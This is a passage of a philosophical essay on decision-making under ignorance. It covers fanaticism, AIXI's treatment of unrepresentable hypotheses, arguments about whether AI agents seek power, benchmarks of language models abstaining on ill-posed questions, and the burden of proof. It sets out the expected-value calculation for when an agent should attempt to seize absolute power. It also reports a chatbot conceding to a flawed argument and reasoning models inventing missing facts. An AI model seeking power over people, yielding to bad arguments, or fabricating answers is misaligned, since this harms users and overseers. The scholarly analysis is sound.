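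Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call *infinity obsession*. If some finite prize makes a tiny chance worth taking, so does an infinite prize, so a reckless agent will give up any finite good for any chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly certain, and correct, that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build a wonderful society or to research ways of achieving infinite value. If they are infinity-obsessed, they will probably spend nearly everything on the research, and continue even as they grow more confident that it will fail. Beckstead and Thomas offer this as a reason to doubt recklessness. Lučiūnas predicts that any sufficiently intelligent machine will behave this way.

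Fanaticism also covers disasters. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it to include the view that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatical agent that hears about outcome X must therefore also consider what terrible things the search might cause, and its choice depends on how *p* compares with *q*.

### Doubts about which theory is right

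An agent may not know whether there should be a limit to how much it values an outcome. Many philosophers think it should treat this like any other uncertainty and average the utilities that different theories assign, weighted by its credence in each theory. If it does, a small credence in a theory that lets tiny probabilities of vast value decide its choices is enough to make the agent choose that way.

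Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 that nothing can be worth more than 3,000 and 0.01 that value has no limit. Assume that the two theories use the same scale and that both value the task at 10. If X is worth *V* without the limit, and *V* is above 3,000, searching has an expected value of

0.003 × (0.99 × 3,000 + 0.01*V*) = 8.91 + 0.00003*V*.

The agent should search if *V* is above about 36,333. The limit has raised this threshold about elevenfold, but it no longer protects the agent from someone who can claim that *V* is as large as they like. Beckstead and Thomas prove a general version of this result, which doesn't require the theories to share a scale in advance. Their proof assumes that each theory ranks simple gambles by expected utility, that the agent's own preferences do too, and that the agent follows the theories whenever they all agree.

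This is the best support in the literature for DL's suggestion that an intelligent agent should allow for values it doesn't yet recognise. An agent that gives some weight to an unlimited theory of value can't ignore every sufficiently grand claim about X. But the result applies only to agents that average across theories. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman instead defend acting on whichever theory the agent thinks most likely. An agent that does this will apply the limit of 3,000 in full and do the task.

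## How formal models of an agent treat what they cannot represent

An agent that averages across theories of value, or across hypotheses about X, needs a list to average over. Computer scientists have defined some agents precisely enough to check what is on the list and what happens to everything else. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate, including ones that involve chance. As in Solomonoff induction, each hypothesis starts with a weight of 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' theorem and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward,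 a calculation that no real computer could carry out in full.

AIXI satisfies regularity for the hypotheses on its list, since it gives each of them a positive weight. But it gives no weight to an environment that no program could generate, and no observation can change that. A world that contains AIXI is one example because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI's own choices are harder to compute than any environment it considers. They repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a video game player, who affects the game by pressing buttons and doesn't think the game is simulating her. AIXI similarly assumes that nothing in its environment can overwrite its way of choosing.

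If the informant tells AIXI that X exists, AIXI receives her words as an observation and can predict what she will say next. It has a hypothesis about X itself only if X would affect its observations or rewards in a way that a program could generate.

### Programs that stop predicting

Some programs on AIXI's list generate observations for a while and then run forever without generating another. Nobody can remove all of them in advance, because no algorithm can identify them in general. They leave a gap in AIXI's predictions. Suppose the next observation is either 0 or 1 and three hypotheses remain (the weights are invented):

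- A hypothesis with a weight of 0.5 predicts 1.
- A hypothesis with a weight of 0.3 predicts 0.
- A hypothesis with a weight of 0.2 has stopped predicting.

AIXI assigns probability 0.5 to the outcome 1 and 0.3 to the outcome 0, leaving 0.2 unassigned. That 0.2 comes from a program on the list, so it isn't a catch-all.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare ways of interpreting the gap. The usual interpretation is that the agent has a 0.2 probability of dying before the next observation. They credit this to Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, who showed in 2016 that the missing probability can be treated as the chance of entering a state with zero reward that the agent never leaves. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to read the gap as total ignorance. The 0.2 could then belong to either observation, so the probability of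 observing 1 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, as in a credal set. A third option is to ignore the gap and divide both probabilities by their total, 0.8, which gives 0.625 and 0.375.

Their "perilous" environment shows why the interpretation matters. At each step, the agent chooses action 1, which pays a reward of 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward counts for half its size at the first step, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third, and so on. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

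1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If ending means death, an agent that always takes action 2 has to survive to collect each reward:

| Step | Probability of surviving | How much a reward counts | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 2 | 1/32 |

The last column adds up to 2/3 if it continues forever, so the agent should play safe.

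Wyeth and Hutter don't work out what happens if the agent ignores the gap. It would then expect a reward of 2 at every step, so the risky policy would be worth 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 2, more than the safe one.

If the gap means ignorance, the agent needs a rule for choosing despite it. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule that assumes the worst. Every reward in this environment is 1 or 2, so the worst case after the gap is a reward of 1 at every step. They note that this makes the risky policy worth more than 2/3, and working through their definition gives 4/3, so even a pessimist should take the risk. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst case would be 0 forever and the risky policy would again be worth 2/3. In that case, an agent that used the maximality rule instead would have no preference, because the risky policy could be worth anything from 2/3 to 2.

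| Interpretation of the gap | Value of the risky policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, with rewards of 1 or 2 | 4/3 | Risky |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst, with 0 also possible | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignored | 2 | Risky |

The death interpretation also makes the choice depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. Suppose the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, so that action 1 gives −2 and action 2 gives −1. If the agent lived forever, this would lower the value of every policy by 3 and change nothing else. For an agent that can die, the safe policy is now worth −2 and the risky one −1/3, so the agent prefers the risky one. Martin and his colleagues also found that agents with only negative rewards can become suicidal. A program that has stopped predicting provides no value for what comes next, which resembles the empty column in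 Lučiūnas's decision table, and the death interpretation sets that value to zero.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the gap tends to match a real chance of death, and they concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Both points seem right. A program may stop generating output because of how someone wrote it, which has nothing to do with whether the agent is in danger.

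Some evidence favours ignoring the gap, though it concerns prediction and not choice. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter study a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations as one sequence. They test it on a world that repeats the agent's last action as its next observation. Some sequences of actions prevent the agent from ever becoming reliably confident of this simple rule. When the agent ignores the gap and rescales its probabilities, it eventually learns any deterministic world that keeps producing observations. However, the sequences that cause the failure are ones an opponent might pick, and the agent might never choose them itself.

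### Unknown actions and goals that lose their meaning

AIXI at least starts with a complete list of its own actions, but a robot might not know that it can jump. Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena deal with this by giving an agent an extra action, "explore", which may reveal an action it was unaware of. The agent can choose to explore without being able to describe what it might find, much as it might search for X.

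Whether exploring works depends on how quickly the chance of a discovery falls. Suppose there is one action left to find, and attempt number *t* finds it with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second and 1/4 on the third. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is 1/(*t* + 1), which approaches zero, so an agent that keeps exploring will eventually find the action. If the probabilities are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability that the first *t* attempts all fail stays above 1/2 however large *t* is. A long run of failures is possible in both cases, so an agent can't tell from one which case it is in. Like the size of the catch-all, the probability of a discovery has to be based on something other than the undiscovered action.

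*Inverse reward design* is a way of building a robot that allows for its stated goal being incomplete. The robot treats the rewards its designer wrote down as evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. Suppose she gave points for crossing paths and grass, and the robot then reaches lava, which she never considered. A robot that took the rewards literally might score lava as zero and take a shortcut across it. A robot built on inverse reward design treats the reward for lava as uncertain. If the shortcut saves 5 points, and the robot estimates that lava is equally likely to be harmless or to lose it 100 points, crossing has an expected value of 5 − 50 = −45, so the robot should go round.

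This is close to what DL asked for, since the robot allows for values that its written goal omits. But it can do so only because the designer's wishes determine what those values are. The robot also needs to recognise lava as something new and to have some idea of how good or bad it could be. Its uncertainty makes it more careful, and it would seek out unfamiliar terrain only if it had reason to think such terrain was likely to be good.

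A goal can also stop making sense as an agent learns more. Peter de Blanc, who proved the theorem about undefined expected utilities, called this an *ontological crisis*, where an "ontology" is an agent's list of the kinds of things that exist. Chemists in 1750 believed that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. Suppose a machine built then had the goal of storing as much phlogiston as possible in a warehouse, and later learned that burning consumes oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist. Its utility function takes an amount of phlogiston as input, but its new model of the world contains no such quantity.

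Suppose a machine's goal depends on the amount of phlogiston in some warehouses, and it learns that phlogiston doesn't exist. It could conclude that every warehouse contains zero phlogiston and that nothing it does matters. It could also look for the nearest equivalent in modern chemistry, perhaps the amount of unburnt fuel, and carry on much as before. Choosing an equivalent is like deciding whether a writer before Newton meant mass or weight, and learning more chemistry won't settle it. A designer who wants the machine to keep working after this discovery must specify in advance how it should translate its goal.

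### Preparing for any goal

DL's argument in *Alignment is not intelligent* begins with an agent that has no goal. The agent reasons that it has no preference now but might have one later, so it should prepare for as many preferences as possible. DL thinks this amounts to seeking power, because power gives an agent more options. He expects an agent with a goal to reach the same conclusion, since it can't be certain that its goal won't change.

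DL first tried the argument on the chatbot Claude, which objected that caring about future preferences is already a kind of goal. Claude later withdrew the objection and said it was convinced, but it was right to object, because an agent that ranks no outcome above another has no reason to prefer being prepared to being unprepared.

His critic on the forum made a similar point about agents that do have goals. He imagined a kind person with a 1% chance of inheriting a disorder that would turn her into a violent psychopath. She would tell her friends to be wary of her and avoid collecting information, such as where they live, that would help her if she later wanted to hurt them. DL replied that it would be reasonable to try to stop yourself while also ordering some torture equipment in case you failed. The critic also imagined someone who hates chocolate but knows he will love it tomorrow.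 It makes sense for him to start collecting it today, but only because he already wants to enjoy himself tomorrow.

The critic's examples show that a future goal affects an agent's choices only through what the agent wants now. An agent may even want to obstruct a future goal. An agent that gives weight to its possible later goals would still need to know how likely each one is. For example, if gathering resources gains 10 when the later goal is making cups and loses 10 when it is using as few resources as possible, gathering them is worthwhile only if the cup-making goal is more likely.

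### Goals chosen at random

The obvious way to represent complete ignorance about a goal is to treat it as picked at random. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers an agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled this way. No outcome is likely to please her more than another, each is as likely to be better than average by a given amount as worse by that amount, and how much she likes some outcomes is no evidence of how much she likes the rest. If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is an opportunity to take over the world.

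Gallow finds some weak tendencies when Sia has more than two options. She is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance, because a gamble averages over several outcomes and an average of random values is rarely extreme. In one of his illustrations, she chooses among three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. She also tends to keep her desires, which is the opposite of what DL predicts for an agent that knows its goal may change.

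Sia's third tendency is to favour options that allow more choices later. Suppose she can either take each day's prize and end the game, or wait for the next one. If there are five prizes and she is equally likely to prefer any of them, she has a 4/5 probability of waiting on the first day. But an option that allows more choices doesn't always give her more power. In another of Gallow's examples, she can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a plan and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

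In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

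Real choices are rarely so one-sided, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will tend to choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions. With four possible outcomes, it works like this:

- In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- In position B, the agent can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

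If the agent is easy to please, so that one outcome is worth 0 to it and the others 1, position A is worth 1, because the agent can rule out the bad outcome from there, and position B is worth 5/6. If the agent is hard to please, so that one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, position A is worth 1/3 and position B is worth 1/2. An agent that knows nothing about its future goal therefore can't tell which position would prepare it better.

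"Random" is ambiguous here in the same way as in Bertrand's problem. Suppose that gaining power would let an agent choose among nine outcomes, while staying as it is would lead to a quiet life. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, power is the better choice with a probability of 9/10. But a quiet life could go in many ways too, and it would be no less correct to count nine kinds of quiet life that the agent can choose among. If each of the 18 outcomes is then equally likely to be its favourite, the probability falls to 1/2.

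A theorist could instead weight goals as AIXI weights hypotheses, by the length of the program that expresses them. But this length depends on the programming language. If making cups takes 10 bits in one language and 40 in another, the two weights for that goal differ by a factor of about a billion. This is less of a problem for hypotheses about the world, because observations can eventually correct a poor starting weight. Observations can correct a goal's weight only if some fact determines what the goal is, as in the example of the letter on Mount Everest. Even then, the agent has more reason to fetch the letter than to prepare for every goal the letter might contain.

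### What power costs

Even if power would help with most goals, it doesn't follow that most agents should seek it. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a machine whose goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by first improving its own intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking (2026)* adds that agents have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of the others. Anyone who predicts that machines will disempower humanity has to show that the machines would accept the loss of everything this destroys in order to gain power.

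DL's examples include this kind of drawback. He first imagines a passenger who checks a bag for free in case it proves useful. This is sensible, and it fits a result Tarsney discusses, that free information never makes an expected-utility maximizer worse off. But DL also lists "a burden" among the effects of putting a mysterious object in a backpack, and a traveller who picked up everything that might be useful would soon have too much to carry.

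Preparing can also go on for too long. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which an agent gets a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first takes a certain action at step *t*. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9 and acting at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, yet an agent that always waits gets nothing. They use the example to show that some utility functions have no best policy. An agent that always prefers a little more preparation would likewise never act and get nothing.

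The case for seeking power is strongest for an agent that could get nearly all of it. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no expected-utility maximizer can do better than that. An agent can have absolute power without taking power from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's gain in power usually reduces what the others can do.

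Suppose an agent's current prospects are worth *C*, gaining absolute power would give it its best possible outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt would leave it with 0. If the attempt fails with probability *p*, its expected value is 1 − *p*, so the agent should try if *p* is below 1 − *C*. When *C* is 0.1, it should accept up to a 90% risk of failure, and when *C* is 0.95, only up to 5%. Tarsney therefore thinks that the usefulness of power does little to help us predict what machines will do in a world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get close to absolute power. It helps more with a machine that has a good chance of near-absolute power, unless its prospects are already excellent. DL's agent without a goal has no value for *C*, so it can't work out how much risk is worth taking.

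## Whether language models tell unanswerable questions from ill-posed ones

Unlike AIXI, a language model such as Claude has no explicit list of hypotheses to inspect, but researchers can compare its answers to questions with different defects. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models this way on over 35,000 unanswerable questions. A model *abstains* if it declines to give a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty, asking for clarification or pointing out a problem with the question. Its *recall* is the share of questions requiring abstention on which it abstains. Another language model scored the answers and agreed with human judges on 88% of a sample.

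The questions fall into six categories. Kirichenko and colleagues give these scores for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta:

| Category | Example | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 0.79 |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *Tom Sawyer*? | 0.53 |
| Out of date | What is a TV series' current audience score? | 0.95 |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 0.73 |
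| Missing context | A counsellor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 0.69 |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the tournament? | 0.82 |

GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, is weak on missing context instead. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports that its accuracy on the same benchmark is 0.845 for false premises and 0.276 for missing context. Accuracy and recall are different measures, but that can't fully explain such a wide gap. Size alone makes little difference, as versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had average recalls of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68.

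These categories don't match the distinction between unknown, vague and undefined claims. If someone asks how much medicine to give a dog without mentioning its weight, the question passes Howard's clarity test, because the clairvoyant knows what the dog weighs. A textbook question that omits a ladder's length is different, because the ladder has no length until someone states one. The benchmark classifies both questions as missing a detail. The prompt closest to a florp is "doable computer circle forest", which the benchmark files under unclear intent. OLMo 7B, a small model, replied that this was a virtual forest for interacting with computer applications.

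The scoring also doesn't distinguish unanswerable questions from ill-posed ones. A model that answers "I don't know" to the question about Orwell gets full credit, although this treats the date as unknown when there is no date. A model could therefore get a perfect score while treating every question as merely unknown. AbstentionBench usefully measures how often models abstain, but not whether they do so for the right reason.

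### Training for reasoning

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning version) | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
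| DeepSeek R1 Distill (reasoning version) | 0.81 | 0.46 |

Recall fell by 28 points in the first pair and 20 in the second, which gives the 24% average drop that they report.

One of their examples asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had removed the first part of the problem, so it no longer gave the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. The working s1.1 produced included several statements that the length was missing, but the model tried 5 metres, then 6 metres, and chose 6√2 metres per second from the four options. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such errors as answers to a different question from the one the user asked, which fits this example well. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but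 fail to express it.

Some of the failure therefore lies in what models output rather than in what they detect. Instructing them in advance to question nonsensical or underspecified requests also helped, raising abstention in both kinds of model.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to always give an answer. This is plausible, but they have little direct evidence for it. When they tested the Tülu 3 models before and after a training stage of this type, average recall fell only from 0.67 to 0.66 in the large version and from 0.53 to 0.51 in the small one.

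Later results on reasoning are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of models that give instructions to robots, found that GPT 5.4 abstained less often at higher levels of reasoning effort. But in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), reasoning raised accuracy on the questions that most strongly presupposed a false claim, from 36.5% to 55.2% for Qwen 3 8B and from 15.5% to 29.6% for GPT-OSS 20B.

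These findings may be compatible. A model that reasons for longer has more chances to recall that Orwell didn't write *Tom Sawyer*. But longer reasoning can't reveal the length of a ladder if nobody has specified it, and it gives the model more chances to invent one.

### False premises and nonsense in 2026

In the robot study, how often models abstained also depended heavily on the type of defect. The study tested six models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, but only 2.6% of the time when it could have referred to more than one object. Some of these failures may be reasonable guesses, since picking one of two cups is often harmless, but guessing isn't reasonable when the robot is about to throw something away.

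*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on users' own devices. On 110 questions with false premises, such as those about the properties of something that doesn't exist, it invented an answer 69.1% of the time. The rate was about 26% for a comparable Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model wrongly refused only 0.7% of 150 ordinary questions.

People who write test questions may make the false premises too easy to spot. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids this by using real questions from one Reddit forum, 500 with a false premise and 500 without. The researchers asked models directly whether each question's premise was sound. Qwen 2.5 7B gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and the others 0.84, so it rated both kinds highly. On an older dataset, models' scores for separating answerable from unanswerable questions had reached 0.97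 to 0.99, but the study attributes most of that success to peculiarities of the dataset.

Models are also more likely to accept a false premise if it helps them finish the task. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) compared unsupported premises that a model could use in its answer with equally unsupported ones that it couldn't, and found that models adopted only the usable ones. This suggests that an agent may accept "outcome X is worth a million" because it can put that premise straight into a calculation.

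*BullshitBench v2*, a test of nonsense prompts by Peter Gostev (petergpt), comes closest to testing florps. According to Steel.dev, which hosts a leaderboard for it, three language models grade each response as clear pushback, a partial challenge or accepted nonsense. In May 2026, GPT-5.5's chat version clearly pushed back on 34 of the 100 prompts, partly challenged 39 and accepted the other 27. The Stack's *claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that most models accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began pushing back on more than 70% of prompts, and later more than 90%.

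Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique, argues that the test rewards blunt refusals to engage, so its scores mix the ability to detect nonsense with a style of reply. This seems right, because a model that notes a flaw and then tries to help gets a lower grade than one that rejects the question, even if both noticed the same flaw. One of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also among the top scorers. The improvement is probably too large for style alone to explain, but the exact ranking deserves little weight.

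### Probabilities that don't add up

A separate line of research checks whether the probabilities that models give are consistent with one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models for the probability of a claim and, separately, for the probability of its negation. They measured a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the two forecasts. If *p* is the probability given to the claim and *q* the probability given to its negation, the measure is

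−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

This is 0 when *p* and *q* add up to 1, and about 0.01 when they are 0.5 and 0.6. Paleka and colleagues counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed on 58% of pairs of a claim and its negation based on questions from forecasting websites, and on 52% of those based on news articles. Its average violation on the first set was 0.07, the score a model would get by assigning a probability of 0.63 to both a claim and its negation. It failed about as often when the two questions in a pair were worded differently but meant the same thing, on 56% and 53% of pairs respectively.

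Credences in a claim and its negation can reasonably add up to less than 1 if the claim may be meaningless, as with the 0.003 and 0.297 for outcome X and its negation. That doesn't justify o1-mini's failures on this check, because Paleka and colleagues had discarded questions with unclear criteria. Passing the check wouldn't show much understanding either. As they point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes it, and such a forecaster would give the same answer to a question about florps.

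In one experiment, asking GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusting its forecasts until they agreed made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the adjustment. It didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their performance on other checks.

Models have advanced a great deal since 2024, so o1-mini's failure rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The problem may persist, though. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Chacha Chen and colleagues among those arguing that models' stated probabilities still break the rules of probability.

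### Whether the numbers guide choices

A probability that a model states works as a credence only if the model's choices depend on it, or on whatever produced it. Smolin and Wilder tested this with nine models and three kinds of question: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a party game is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each kind had 500 cases, and for each case they gave every model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then checked whether a single number for each case, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict all the model's responses to that case.

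Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. A prompt might instruct the model to act if the probability is above 1/3, state that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. If the probability is *p*, the bet's expected value is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1, so it is worth taking only when *p* is above 1/3.

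The strongest models behaved much as if they had one degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder used one set of responses to predict another, and the predictions ranked cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted over 90% as well as all the other responses combined. GPT-5.6 Terra's decisions also closely followed the thresholds in its instructions. Weaker models' responses changed with the wording, and these models often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt called the decision a bet.

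This is good evidence that stated probabilities mean something in capable models, but the "decisions" were also just answers to prompts. The degree of belief is not very stable either. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

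*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which is that once an observer knows a model's stated probability, the model's action should not help them predict the truth any better. Suppose a model gives two patients the same 30% probability of being ill but orders a medical test only for the one who turns out to be ill. If this happens regularly, the model must be acting on information that its stated probabilities leave out.

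*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates that agents settle on an action a median of 49% of the way through their reasoning. Much of the text after that point may justify a choice already made, so a probability that appears late in the reasoning may not have influenced the action.

Paleka and colleagues used well-defined questions, as did Smolin and Wilder, so their results don't show how models respond to meaningless claims. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right answer among the options and once with only wrong ones. An experimenter could adapt this design by asking for the probability that there is a valve in the next room, then for the probability that there is a florp, and offering a bet on each. A model that can distinguish the two cases should request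 a definition of "florp" before pricing that bet.

Vast payoffs also raise the question of whether models follow the expected-value rule at all. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value although people offer only small sums for it. The paper warns that a model can make a human-like bid without deciding as a person would. When the researchers capped the number of tosses or let the models play repeatedly, many bids moved towards the exact mathematical answer, which is $10 if, for example, the game ends without a prize after ten tosses.

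A model's modest bid in the original game is weak evidence that it would resist Pascal's mugger, because the game is famous and models have probably learned from their training text that people bid low. The game also gives every probability, whereas the mugger's victim has to come up with one.

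## Who has to prove what

An agent that asks what "florp" means before betting on florps leaves the next step to whoever used the word. Under *AGI is uncontrollable, alignment is impossible*, Lučiūnas did the reverse. When a commenter suggested that his phrase might be nonsense, he asked the commenter to prove it. Demands like this are about the burden of proof, an expression that covers at least three duties:

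- The *burden of definition* is the duty to say what would make a claim true.
- The *burden of evidence* is the duty to give reasons for thinking that the claim is true.
- The *burden of action* is the duty to show that someone should act on the claim, given how likely it is and what a mistake would cost.

Suppose a neighbour tells you there is a gas leak in your kitchen but can't say why she thinks so. She has met the burden of definition, since you know what a gas leak is, but not the burden of evidence. Opening a window is probably still worthwhile, because it takes a few seconds and a leak could kill you.

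### What each side asked for in 2023

The commenter wanted a definition and denied trying to prove Lučiūnas wrong. The commenter had already allowed that alignment might be impossible for some other reason, since a bad argument that the sun will rise tomorrow doesn't mean it won't. Lučiūnas answered as if the commenter had denied that infinite outcomes exist, and also asked for proof that "an outcome with infinite utility does not exist". Nobody could prove both that a claim is meaningless and that it is false, because a meaningless claim can't be false.

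The burden of definition normally falls on the speaker because the speaker only has to give one meaning, while a listener who wanted to show that there is none would have to rule out every meaning the speaker might have had in mind. Lučiūnas could have met this burden by finding an extension of utility theory and arguing within it. He could have looked for one in the bibliography that another participant offered to compile on the problems infinite utilities cause.

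The commenter compared Lučiūnas to a wrestler who, when pinned to the mat, argues that he isn't pinned because his little finger can still move. This is a little unfair. If any probability above zero is enough to decide the choice, as Lučiūnas believes, then he only needs to show that the probability isn't zero. But his whole case then depends on the step from "you can't prove it is nonsense" to "it has a positive probability", which the commenter had good reason to reject.

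Later in the thread, a participant objected that infinite utilities leave most actions with an infinite or undefined expected value. Lučiūnas replied that the fact that things "break down" is "not a valid argument", and that something is possible if nobody can deny it. The participant's objection was about the burden of action. Even if an infinite outcome is possible, Lučiūnas still has to show that the agent's decision rule requires the agent to act on that possibility.

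### Arguing from ignorance

Since John Locke, philosophers have treated it as a fallacy to conclude that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. They call this the *argument from ignorance*. The standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't."

Lučiūnas's inference is more modest, because he concludes only that his claim has some probability. For a claim that the agent understands and hasn't ruled out, this conclusion is close to regularity. Some philosophers also think that anyone who calls something impossible must argue for it, unless the impossibility is obvious, which would put some of the burden of proof on his critics. But they can't make that argument until they know what the claim means.

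The best-known illustration of the burden of proof is Bertrand Russell's teapot. In 1952, Russell imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars and is too small for any telescope to detect. He thought it would be absurd to expect people to believe this just because nobody could disprove it.

The teapot differs from a florp because everyone knows what would make the claim true, so Howard's clairvoyant could settle it immediately. People can also give it a probability. This should be very low, because teapots are made in potteries and nobody in 1952 could get one into orbit around the sun. It should be slightly higher now, since SpaceX launched a car into orbit around the sun in 2018 and someone could have hidden a teapot in it. What people know about teapots and rockets is the reason to doubt the claim, and the lack of sightings gives no further reason.

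*Hitchens's razor*, named after the journalist Christopher Hitchens, is the rule that no one needs evidence to dismiss a claim made without evidence. Lučiūnas cites it for nearly the opposite idea, that any proposition is possible until someone disproves it. On the usual reading, his critics could dismiss the infinite outcome if he gave no evidence for it.

One participant in a later discussion with Lučiūnas pointed out that a claim without evidence can't have a credibility of zero, because its opposite would then be certain. "Dismiss" is therefore ambiguous, since a person can decline to spend time on the teapot without being certain that it isn't there. The participant added that if there are *N* rival claims, each has a credibility of at most 1/*N*, but that limit applies only to their average. A detective could reasonably give three suspects probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, which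 average 1/3.

Another participant called the razor a rule of thumb, not a rule of logic. When Lučiūnas wrote that every assumption is incorrect unless there is evidence for it, the same participant jokingly asked whether he had any evidence for that assumption. Lučiūnas's rule is incorrect by its own standard unless there is evidence for it.

That participant also thought people can know that something is possible without building it or formally proving it. Nobody needs a proof to know that a programmer could make a copy of Facebook that is red instead of blue. The burden of evidence is therefore usually lighter than a burden of proof, and Lučiūnas asked for too much by asking for proof.

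Each side of a dispute can accuse the other of arguing from ignorance. *Hume's law* is the principle that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims about what is. *AGI is impossible to control*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, argues that Hume's law assumes there are no objective norms, and that relying on it is an argument from ignorance because nobody knows whether there are any. But Hume's law is about inference, so it could hold even if objective norms existed. And if nobody knows whether they exist, that favours neither side.

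Philosophy Now's *I Dont Believe It* describes the same pattern in debates about religion, where each side treats its own view as the default and waits for the other to disprove it. It recommends that the two sides agree on who has the burden of proof before they start. That would help, though they might find this just as hard to agree on as whether God exists.

### What a failed search is worth

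Some arguments from ignorance can be good. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" has much the same form as the argument about ghosts, but it can be a good reason to take the drug. Oaksford and Hahn (2004) use probabilities to explain the difference in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*. They think the textbook examples are weak arguments of a legitimate kind.

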